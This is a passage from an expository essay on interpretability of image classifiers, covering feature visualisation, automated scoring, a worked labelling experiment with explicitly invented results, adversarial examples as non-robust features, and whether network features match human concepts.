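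A second method uses silent units. Suppose a filter's output never exceeds 10 on a photograph but reaches 50 on an optimised image. An extra unit that computes max(0, output − 10) is zero for every photograph and 40 for the optimised image. With units like this, Geirhos and colleagues made all 512 units in a layer of a ResNet-50 produce almost the same optimised image without changing the network's accuracy. A group of silent units that IFM merged could also have a vivid optimised image, even though it never fires on a photograph.

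Few people would sabotage a network in this way, so the researchers also examined ordinary networks. If an optimised image for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. They found that the network processes optimised images largely along different paths from photographs. They still consider the method useful for exploration, but they prove that its results are guaranteed to be reliable only when one already knows a lot about the network.

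These findings do not apply directly to the published pictures of equivalent groups, because those pictures start from real photographs. But the findings are a reason not to replace those pictures with optimised images and treat the result as confirmation.

#### A newer method and its human study

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes a picture's activations in several layers resemble those for a set of real reference images, rather than pushing one activation as high as possible. For a unit inside the network, the references are the image patches that activate it most. VITAL also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit, so grass that merely appears behind many birds should be left out of the picture.

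In one study, 58 people rated how well the pictures matched a class name or a unit's reference images, and they rated VITAL's pictures as better matches than those from older methods. They also described some pictures in their own words, and their descriptions of VITAL's pictures were closer to the correct class name. They did this only for output units, whose meaning is known from the class labels. For units inside the network, they rated how well the pictures matched the reference images.

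A second study, with 42 people, included a multiple-choice test on nine units inside a ResNet50. Participants chose correctly 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with an older method based on Fourier transforms. These percentages fit 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, so VITAL's lead over MACO is eight answers.

Neither study compared the pictures with plain photographs, which had worked better than optimised images in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues. The comparison matters especially for VITAL, which builds its pictures from the activations of photographs. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the references for a class, CLIP's accuracy in recognising the pictures fell from 67% to 47%. The clarity of a picture may therefore depend heavily on the choice of references. If all the references for a wheel group showed trucks,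 VITAL might produce a convincing truck even if the group responded to the road.

### Programs in place of people

Experiments with human judges are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. However, a written definition cannot easily replace human judgement. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* points out that many everyday categories have no known set of necessary and sufficient conditions, so it treats human judgement as the standard that an automatic score has to match.

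Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the prediction task. Their program measures how similar each of the two new photographs looks to the examples and to the contrast images, and uses this to calculate the probability of choosing correctly. The unit's score is the average over many trials. The score correlates well with the human results, and the project's website, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports that it reproduces the human ranking of the nine networks.

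However, the program's agreement with people is only as informative as the task. If every example shows a truck and every contrast image shows a frog, the program will choose a truck over a frog by overall resemblance, whether the unit responds to wheels, roads or whole trucks. A person will do the same. Both can get a high score by ruling out the frog, and their agreement would then partly reflect this shared shortcut.

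Colin and colleagues see a conflict between the automatic score and their own results, because the program scored VGG16 higher (89.3%, against 87.4% for ResNet50) while their participants did better on ResNet50. But the program had scored units, and participants did better on ResNet50 only with directions. With units, they scored 77.1% on VGG16 and 76.2% on ResNet50, the same order as the program's, although the difference was not significant. The automatic score may therefore match people's results well on units and still be misleading about which network people understand better through directions.

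Other programs score words, such as CLIP, which the 2026 study of transformers used to measure how well each participant's description fitted the image areas where the feature was most active. The results were similar with six other models that connect images and text (correlations of 0.74 to 0.94). But such models learn from images with accompanying text, so they may share biases. For example, text that accompanies a photograph of a truck probably mentions the truck more often than its wheels, so a model might score "truck" above "wheels" for a unit that detects wheels.

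Automatic judges' scores can also depend on something other than the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes structural shortcuts that could inflate scores on public data for evaluating automatic explanations. The data are text, but it also makes sense to check image judges by giving them a label that belongs to a different unit. If the score hardly changes, the judge was not using the label.

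### A test of the "wheel" label

The following design combines blind naming with prediction. It assumes a group from the CIFAR-10 VGG16, and all the results in it are invented.

1. Fix the merging threshold before anyone sees a picture, and drop members that never fire on the training images.
2. Split the 10,000 test images in half, one half for naming and the other for prediction.
3. Make a sheet of 16 enlarged images that activate the group. Draw them from its whole range of activity, and outline the areas where it is active.
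4. Make the same kind of sheet for ten control groups. Each contains as many units as the wheel group, from the same layer, but no near-copies. The controls should fire about as often and on a similar mix of trucks, cars and other classes.
5. Ask 30 people to write down what the outlined areas on each sheet have in common. Nobody mentions wheels, and "nothing" is an acceptable answer.
6. Have two other people sort the answers by meaning, for example by putting "tyre" with "wheel", without knowing which sheet each answer came from.

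*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic for agreement between people. A version for many judges is

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the probability that two people who saw the same sheet gave the same answer, and Pₑ is the probability for two people who saw different sheets. Suppose 21 of the 30 people write "wheel" for the group, six write "car" and three give answers that nobody else gives. Then

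P = (21 × 20 + 6 × 5) / (30 × 29) = 0.52

If Pₑ is 0.20, κ is 0.40. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than between different sheets, and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa alone is not enough, because it would be just as high if the same 21 people had all written "truck".

The prediction stage needs new participants and the other half of the images. Each question shows two photographs of the same class, one that activates the feature group and one that does not, so that participants cannot answer correctly by recognizing the class alone. Some of the activating photographs should activate the group only moderately. If the group responds to nearly every truck, the pairs will need edited photographs, one with the wheels painted over and the other with an equal area painted over elsewhere.

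Three groups of 60 people answer 40 questions. One group sees no label, one sees the label "wheel", and one sees a rival label such as "underside of a vehicle". *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the usefulness of an explanation as accuracy with it minus accuracy without it. The table shows one possible outcome that would favour "wheel" and one that would not.

| Label given | Correct, if "wheel" is the better label | Correct, if it is not |
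|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 52% |
| "Underside of a vehicle" | 61% | 73% |
| "Wheel" | 74% | 72% |

In the last column, the word "wheel" helps by 20 points, which would look like a success if nobody had tested the rival.

The researchers should write down in advance what would count against the label. The label fails if fewer than half of the blind namers write "wheel" or a synonym, or if "wheel" improves prediction no more than the rival does. It also fails if people write "wheel" about as often for the control groups. For example, 25 such answers out of 30 would be no reason to single out the equivalent group if a typical control group received 24.

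## Evidence that classifiers use features people have no words for

If the wheel group passed a test of this kind, the result would justify that group's label but would be little evidence about the rest of the network. If a classifier also relies on patterns that people cannot see or name, a list of labelled groups gives an incomplete account of how it reaches its answers, however well each label fits. Better methods might resolve some of the problems with polysemantic units and disagreements over names, but they would not help where the features themselves differ from human concepts.

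### Training on images that look mislabelled

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change a classifier's answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alterations change patterns that help predict the class, whereas many researchers had treated the errors as flaws in the network.

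"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker alters every image, within a fixed limit, to make y × f as small as possible.

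Suppose every truck has an outline signal of 10 and a faint signal of 0.1 somewhere in its pixels, every horse has −10 and −0.1, and an attacker can shift either signal by 0.2. After scaling, both features equal the class label y (1 for trucks, −1 for horses), so each has a usefulness of 1. Under attack, the outline's usefulness is still (10 − 0.2)/10 = 0.98, but the faint signal's drops to (0.1 − 0.2)/0.1 = −1, which makes it a non-robust feature. Ordinary training doesn't favor the outline, because both features predict the class perfectly on unaltered images.

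To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which they were the only useful ones:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick a new class for it, such as "cat".
2. Alter the pixels slightly until an ordinary trained network classifies the image as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images and labels, and test it on normal images with correct labels.

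They picked the new class either at random or by a fixed swap, such as every dog becoming a cat. The table gives the accuracy on normal test images. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed swap | 43.7% | 64.4% |

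Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed swap is the harder test because the features people can see in the images now reliably predict the wrong class. A network that learned to call anything doglike a cat would misclassify every normal dog and score close to 0%. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the alterations. With random labels, the alterations might also have slightly strengthened visible features of the new class. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Goh that found this contributed only a small amount of accuracy.

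The experiment shows that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class, and that a network can learn to classify using only these patterns. It doesn't measure how much an ordinary network relies on them when it can also use visible features. Ilyas and colleagues also warn that methods that make explanations look more sensible to people can hide these features. In a picture of the wheel group, a faint pattern would be easy to miss beside the strong outline of a wheel.

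### What the faint patterns could be

A pattern people don't notice may still be part of something they can name. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive pieces of nameable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, labels for these features would be roughly right but too coarse to predict how the network reacts to changes nobody can see.

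Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Features in superposition outnumber the units, so their directions overlap, and activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can use this to raise a target feature without changing what it normally responds to. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with the target by 0.05, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1. Each adds only 0.005 to the target, but together they add 0.5.

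On this account, people could have a word for every feature involved. The alteration looks like noise because it slightly changes many unrelated features at once. A network trained on the mislabelled images could still learn from them, because the alterations contain combinations of features that are useful on normal images.

The evidence comes mainly from toy models, small networks that squeeze 100 input features into 20 units and then rebuild them. More superposition made these models easier to attack, and training on attacked inputs reduced superposition. For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18s that others had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more resistant networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They could not change superposition directly in a real network to test whether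 doing so made the network harder to attack.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combined the two accounts in the same kind of toy model. The model had 100 input features, 30 strong (multiplied by 6) and 70 weak (multiplied by 0.2). Training on attacked inputs made it drop exactly the 70 weak features, even at settings where ordinary training kept all 100. But the design made this outcome likely, because the attacks were typically more than four times as large as the highest value a weak feature could take, so the weak features carried almost no reliable information under attack. The model also rebuilds its input instead of classifying it.

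Some attacks may not exploit any feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that such cases exist. A successful attack is therefore not enough to show that a network uses a feature people have no words for. It is much stronger evidence if a network trained on the altered images then classifies normal images accurately.

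In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether non-robust features should count as features. They used another of Ilyas and colleagues' constructions, which changes the pixels of one image until a network's last hidden layer responds as it would to a second. An ordinary network produces an image that still looks like the first but contains the second's non-robust features, while a network trained to resist attacks produces one that contains robust features.

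Li and colleagues then trained networks on each set with class labels and with three self-supervised methods. For each of the four methods, they divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy after training on the original images. The 2019 study used only class labels, and Li and colleagues quote its CIFAR-10 ratios as 0.854 for robust features and 0.823 for non-robust ones. In the worst of the four methods, the ratio was still 0.791 for robust features but only 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

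This is a good reason to doubt that these shortcuts capture anything essential about dogs or trucks. But it does little to support the claim that classifier features generally match human concepts, because image classifiers learn from class labels, the setting where the shortcuts work.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

A more hopeful reply is that a different method, adversarial training, gives networks more human-like features. Each training step searches for the small change to an image that raises the error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. This makes a feature useless if an invisible change can reverse it.

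Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ResNet-50s with and without adversarial training. They altered one photograph until the last hidden layer responded almost as it did to a second, unrelated photograph. The result still looked like the first photograph when they used the ordinary network, but came to look like the second when they used the adversarially trained one. Images optimised for single units of the adversarially trained network also showed recognisable things without the usual corrections, and they showed the same things whatever image the optimisation started from.

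Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with people in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from noise and changed it until a chosen layer of a network responded as it did to a photograph. People then sorted these images into 16 categories, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For ten ordinarily trained networks, people's accuracy fell from layer to layer and ended near chance, although the networks classified the images as confidently as the photographs. People did no better on images made from the last layers of self-supervised networks.

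Every unit in the matched layer responds to these noise images much as it does to the original photographs, so a late-layer group labelled "wheel" would respond to an image in which nobody can see a wheel. The label could still be accurate for photographs. The problem may also be smaller for the published groups, which come from the middle of VGG16, because in Feather and colleagues' networks the images from earlier layers were easier to recognise.

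Adversarial training made the images easier to recognise in all five vision networks that Feather and colleagues first tried, while training with random alterations of the same size did not help. Even after adversarial training, images from the late layers remained harder to recognise than photographs. The improvement does not seem to come from resistance to attack. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, how well a network withstood attacks was not significantly correlated with how recognisable its images were (correlation 0.31).

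Later work has found large gaps even in the most resistant networks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how broad a class is for a network. They repeatedly started from noise and adjusted it until the network gave one class a probability above 90%. To estimate the number of directions in which the resulting images vary, they used

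(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λ's are the variances along the sample's main directions. If images vary equally in ten directions and in no others, the result is 10²/10 = 10.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The images that an ordinary network accepted as one class varied in about 3,060 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. The figure was still about 250 for the most resistant to attack of the 18 networks studied. In a network that classified 71% of test images correctly under attack, samples from a few of the narrowest classes, such as deer and dog, were recognisable pictures. Most other samples looked like noise.

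The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because it compares every image a network classifies as a cat with only the cat photographs in a dataset. People also recognise cats in sketches, cartoons and grainy images, though nobody would call the noise images cats.

A network that resembles human perception in one respect may not resemble it in others. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports that nine adversarially trained networks were no more similar to the visual areas of macaque brains than ordinary networks.

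### Texture and shape

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. These networks tend to classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant, while most people would call it a cat. Training on images with altered textures makes networks rely more on shape.

People have words for many textures, such as "furry" and "striped", so a preference for texture doesn't make features nameless. But someone might label a group "leg" when it responds to the hair on the leg. Much of the mismatch also remains when networks are trained to rely less on texture. Feather and colleagues found that two such networks produced images as hard to recognise as those of ordinary networks.

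### What people and networks find similar

In an odd-one-out task, people see three objects and choose the one that fits least well with the others. Researchers can run the same task on a network by comparing its activations for each pair of objects. If the similarity is 0.8 for a truck and a car, 0.3 for the truck and a horse, and 0.25 for the car and the horse, the horse is the odd one out. From many such choices, researchers can work out dimensions that predict them, such as how animal-like or how round an object is.

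*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) applies this approach to both people and networks. Many of the networks' dimensions were interpretable. People relied mainly on semantic dimensions (what an object is), whereas networks relied mainly on visual ones (how it looks). On closer comparison, the networks' dimensions only approximated human ones and were less consistent. A name that suits a dimension's clearest examples might therefore fit its other examples poorly.

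The size of the mismatch depends on training. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that ImageNet classifiers made many errors even on sets of three images where people's choices should be very consistent. Networks trained on images with text made almost none.

Suresh, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Categories vs Semantic Features*, trained two AlexNets on the same 330,000 images from 86 categories, changing only the task. One learned to name each image's category, and the other to list the semantic features people had given for that category. The second matched people's similarity judgements better, partly because the feature lists already contain information about similarity. A truck and a car share "has wheels" and "has an engine", whereas the class labels don't encode that a truck is more like a car than like a horse. Even so, the result suggests that learning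 to classify puts little pressure on a network to organise objects as people do.

However, a classifier may contain features that match human concepts among many others. In *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models* (2025), researchers pruned a model's features to bring it closer to human judgements about one category at a time, such as animals or food. The pruning kept different features for different categories. Because human judgements guided the pruning, a closer match is convincing only if it holds for judgements that weren't used to choose the features. If it does, some of the model's existing features fit human concepts, but which ones fit depends on the category.

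All these studies concern whole layers. Rotating a layer's activations mixes its units but preserves every distance and angle between images, so every odd-one-out choice stays the same. A layer's similarities could therefore match people's judgments perfectly even if no one could name any of its units or groups of units.

### Whether a concept stays the same across contexts

A label also implies that the network represents the concept in much the same way wherever it appears. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested this in *Do vision models know that three is three?* with 46 vision models and ten changes, such as from two to three or from clean to dirty. They showed the numbers as handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres.

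Within each kind of image, such as digits or fingers, Sonthalia and colleagues paired images of two with similar images of three and subtracted the activations. If the model represents the change from two to three as a direction, these differences should point the same way. The researchers compared each difference with the average of the others using cosine similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated directions. They also compared the average for one kind with the differences for another. The table gives the share of tests in which the cosine similarities were significantly higher than for random pairs of images.

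| Change | Within one kind of image | Between kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| All ten changes | 99.1% | 52.2% |

In a vision transformer trained on class labels, the directions for the change from two to three had an average cosine between 0.45 and 0.59 within each kind of image. Between kinds, eight of the twelve comparisons were no better than random, and the other four were significant but had cosines of only 0.03 to 0.05. This model therefore has almost nothing that deserves the general label "three". In CLIP, all twelve comparisons between kinds were significant, with cosines from 0.08 to 0.29. Models with stronger directions within each kind of image also tended to have more agreement between kinds.

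Directions for object parts may carry over to new images more easily than directions for numbers. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that directions carry over when the visual evidence stays the same, as a dog's shape does from a photograph to a sketch. A truck's wheel and a bicycle's wheel are both round, so one feature group could plausibly respond to both, but testing its label only on photographs of trucks wouldn't show whether it does.

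### Splitting a classifier into a labelled part and a remainder

These results concern particular mismatches and do not show how much of a classifier's behaviour named concepts can account for. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) developed a way to estimate that share in *ELUDE*. Their explanation approximates each class score as a sum of two parts:

score = W · a + V · (U · f)

Here, a is a list of ones and zeros marking which labelled things, such as a bed or the sky, appear in the image, and f is the list of activations in the network's last hidden layer. U combines these activations into a small number of unlabelled dimensions, and W and V are weights.

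Ramaswamy and colleagues first fit W so that the labels predict as many of the network's answers as they can. They then fix W and fit the unlabelled part to what the labels don't predict. If they fit both parts at once, the unlabelled part could reproduce the network's answers by itself, which would make the labels redundant.

One study used labels for 112 objects and parts to predict the answers of a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes. When the network only had to separate indoor from outdoor scenes, six labels (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) predicted 95.7% of its answers. With 16 scene categories, the labels predicted only 46.2%. The fair comparison is with 78.0%, the most that a linear explanation could reach on these photographs using all of the network's last-layer activations. Adding eight unlabelled dimensions to the labels raised the share predicted from 46.2% to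 over 75%.

The 46.2% figure depends heavily on common scenes. Labels alone identified 99% of the images that the network classified as "home or hotel", but none of the images it assigned to seven of the 16 categories. Ramaswamy and colleagues think this is partly because their photographs included far more homes than some other scenes.

The figure may also include answers that the network reaches without using those concepts. If the network recognised bedrooms from a faint pattern in the bedding, the label "bed" would still predict its answers. The 112 labels are also a small vocabulary, and some of what they left unexplained can be named. When Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated the unlabelled dimensions, they found one dimension that seemed to respond to castle-like buildings.

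Their most surprising result concerns a concept bottleneck model, a network trained to represent a named bird attribute with each unit in one layer and to base its final answer on those units. Correct attribute labels predicted only 29.4% of its answers, little more than the 26.6% for an ordinary ResNet18 trained on the same birds. With eight unlabelled dimensions, the figure rose above 80%. The likely reason is that the exact strength of each unit's activation carries information beyond whether the named attribute is present.

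### Does a good classifier need human concepts?

People sometimes reason that a network which recognises trucks so well must have the concepts that people use to recognise trucks. The argument against this has two premises:

1. Training strengthens any pattern that helps to predict the labels.
2. Some patterns that help to predict the labels match no human concept.
3. Therefore a classifier can succeed without human concepts, and its success is no proof that it has them.

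The first premise describes how training works. The mislabelled images are good evidence for the second, unless the faint patterns turn out to be pieces or mixtures of things people can name. The conclusion is only about what success requires, so it leaves open whether the wheel group meets Freiesleben's conditions for representing wheels. Someone has to check those conditions for each part of a network.

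A feature with no name might still be a real pattern in the world that people miss. One argument for this is that a pattern is real if it supports correct predictions about new cases, as non-robust features do on normal test images. The objection is that this standard is too easy to meet. Suppose every truck photograph in a dataset came from one camera that left a faint mark in the corner. The mark would predict "truck" on the test images too, but it would reveal something only about the camera. Li and colleagues' stricter standard, usefulness under several ways of training, would not automatically exclude the mark either. A better test would use photographs from other cameras and places.

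A further position accepts that existing words are insufficient and proposes to add new ones:

1. To understand a classifier, people need to talk about the features it uses.
2. No existing word fits some of these features.
3. People can learn a new word for a feature from examples.
4. Therefore people should coin words for the features that lack them.

Researchers have already coined a term, "high-low frequency detector", for a pattern with no everyday name. Freiesleben's definition of a human concept requires only one person who uses the concept and can communicate about it, so a new word can turn a nonhuman concept into a human one. In Borowski and colleagues' study, participants could often predict what would activate a unit even when its images suggested no obvious concept, which gives the third premise some support.

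The premise that people can learn to apply a new word by looking at examples is weakest for non-robust features, because people can't see the difference between an example and a counterexample. They would need an instrument, as they do for ultraviolet markings on flowers. A new word for a mixed unit, such as one that responds to cat faces and car fronts, would describe the unit correctly but wouldn't help anyone see why the two belong together.

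### Whether good models converge

The most optimistic view is that the mismatch will shrink as models improve. *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, a blog post on this debate, sets out the argument that Huh and colleagues made for it in 2024 as the "Platonic representation hypothesis":

1. Images and texts are observations of the same world.
2. Certain training methods teach a model which observations tend to occur together.
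3. If the observations lose little information, the same things occur together in images as in texts.
4. Therefore capable models of images and of text will come to agree about what is similar to what.

For example, if wheels appear in 5% of scenes, roads in 20% and both in 4%, they occur together four times as often as they would by chance (0.04/(0.05 × 0.20) = 4). A model of photographs and a model of captions could both learn this ratio. Huh and colleagues also reported that more capable vision and language models had more similar representations.

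The third premise is doubtful, because a caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, and many different photographs fit the same caption. The second premise covers methods that learn which items belong together, and a classifier trained on a fixed list of labels isn't clearly one of them.

A 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues, described in the post, also weakened the evidence. It measured how often an image model and a text model agree on an item's nearest neighbour. Agreement fell from about 0.135 among 1,024 items to about 0.001 among some 15 million. Some decline is inevitable when there are more neighbours to choose from, but agreement between two versions of the same image model stayed stable as the collection grew, so the measure still worked. The image and text models both got better at finding neighbours of the right class but still disagreed on the exact item.

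Even if networks converged fully on the same similarity structure, that would not supply a label for each unit. Human concepts would also need to have that structure, and the networks' units would need to divide it where words do. Matching similarities cannot establish the second condition, because rotating a network's representation preserves the similarities but changes what each unit responds to.

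According to the same post, Dravid and colleagues (2023) found individual units with similar meanings in independently trained vision models, including some for wheels. This makes it more plausible that training regularly produces wheel detectors, rather than one VGG16 network having learned one by accident. But Feather and colleagues found that when people could not recognise the images that matched a photograph for one network, other networks tended to fail on them too. Part of what each network responds to is therefore specific to that network, and a label that fits a group in one network may fit no group in another.
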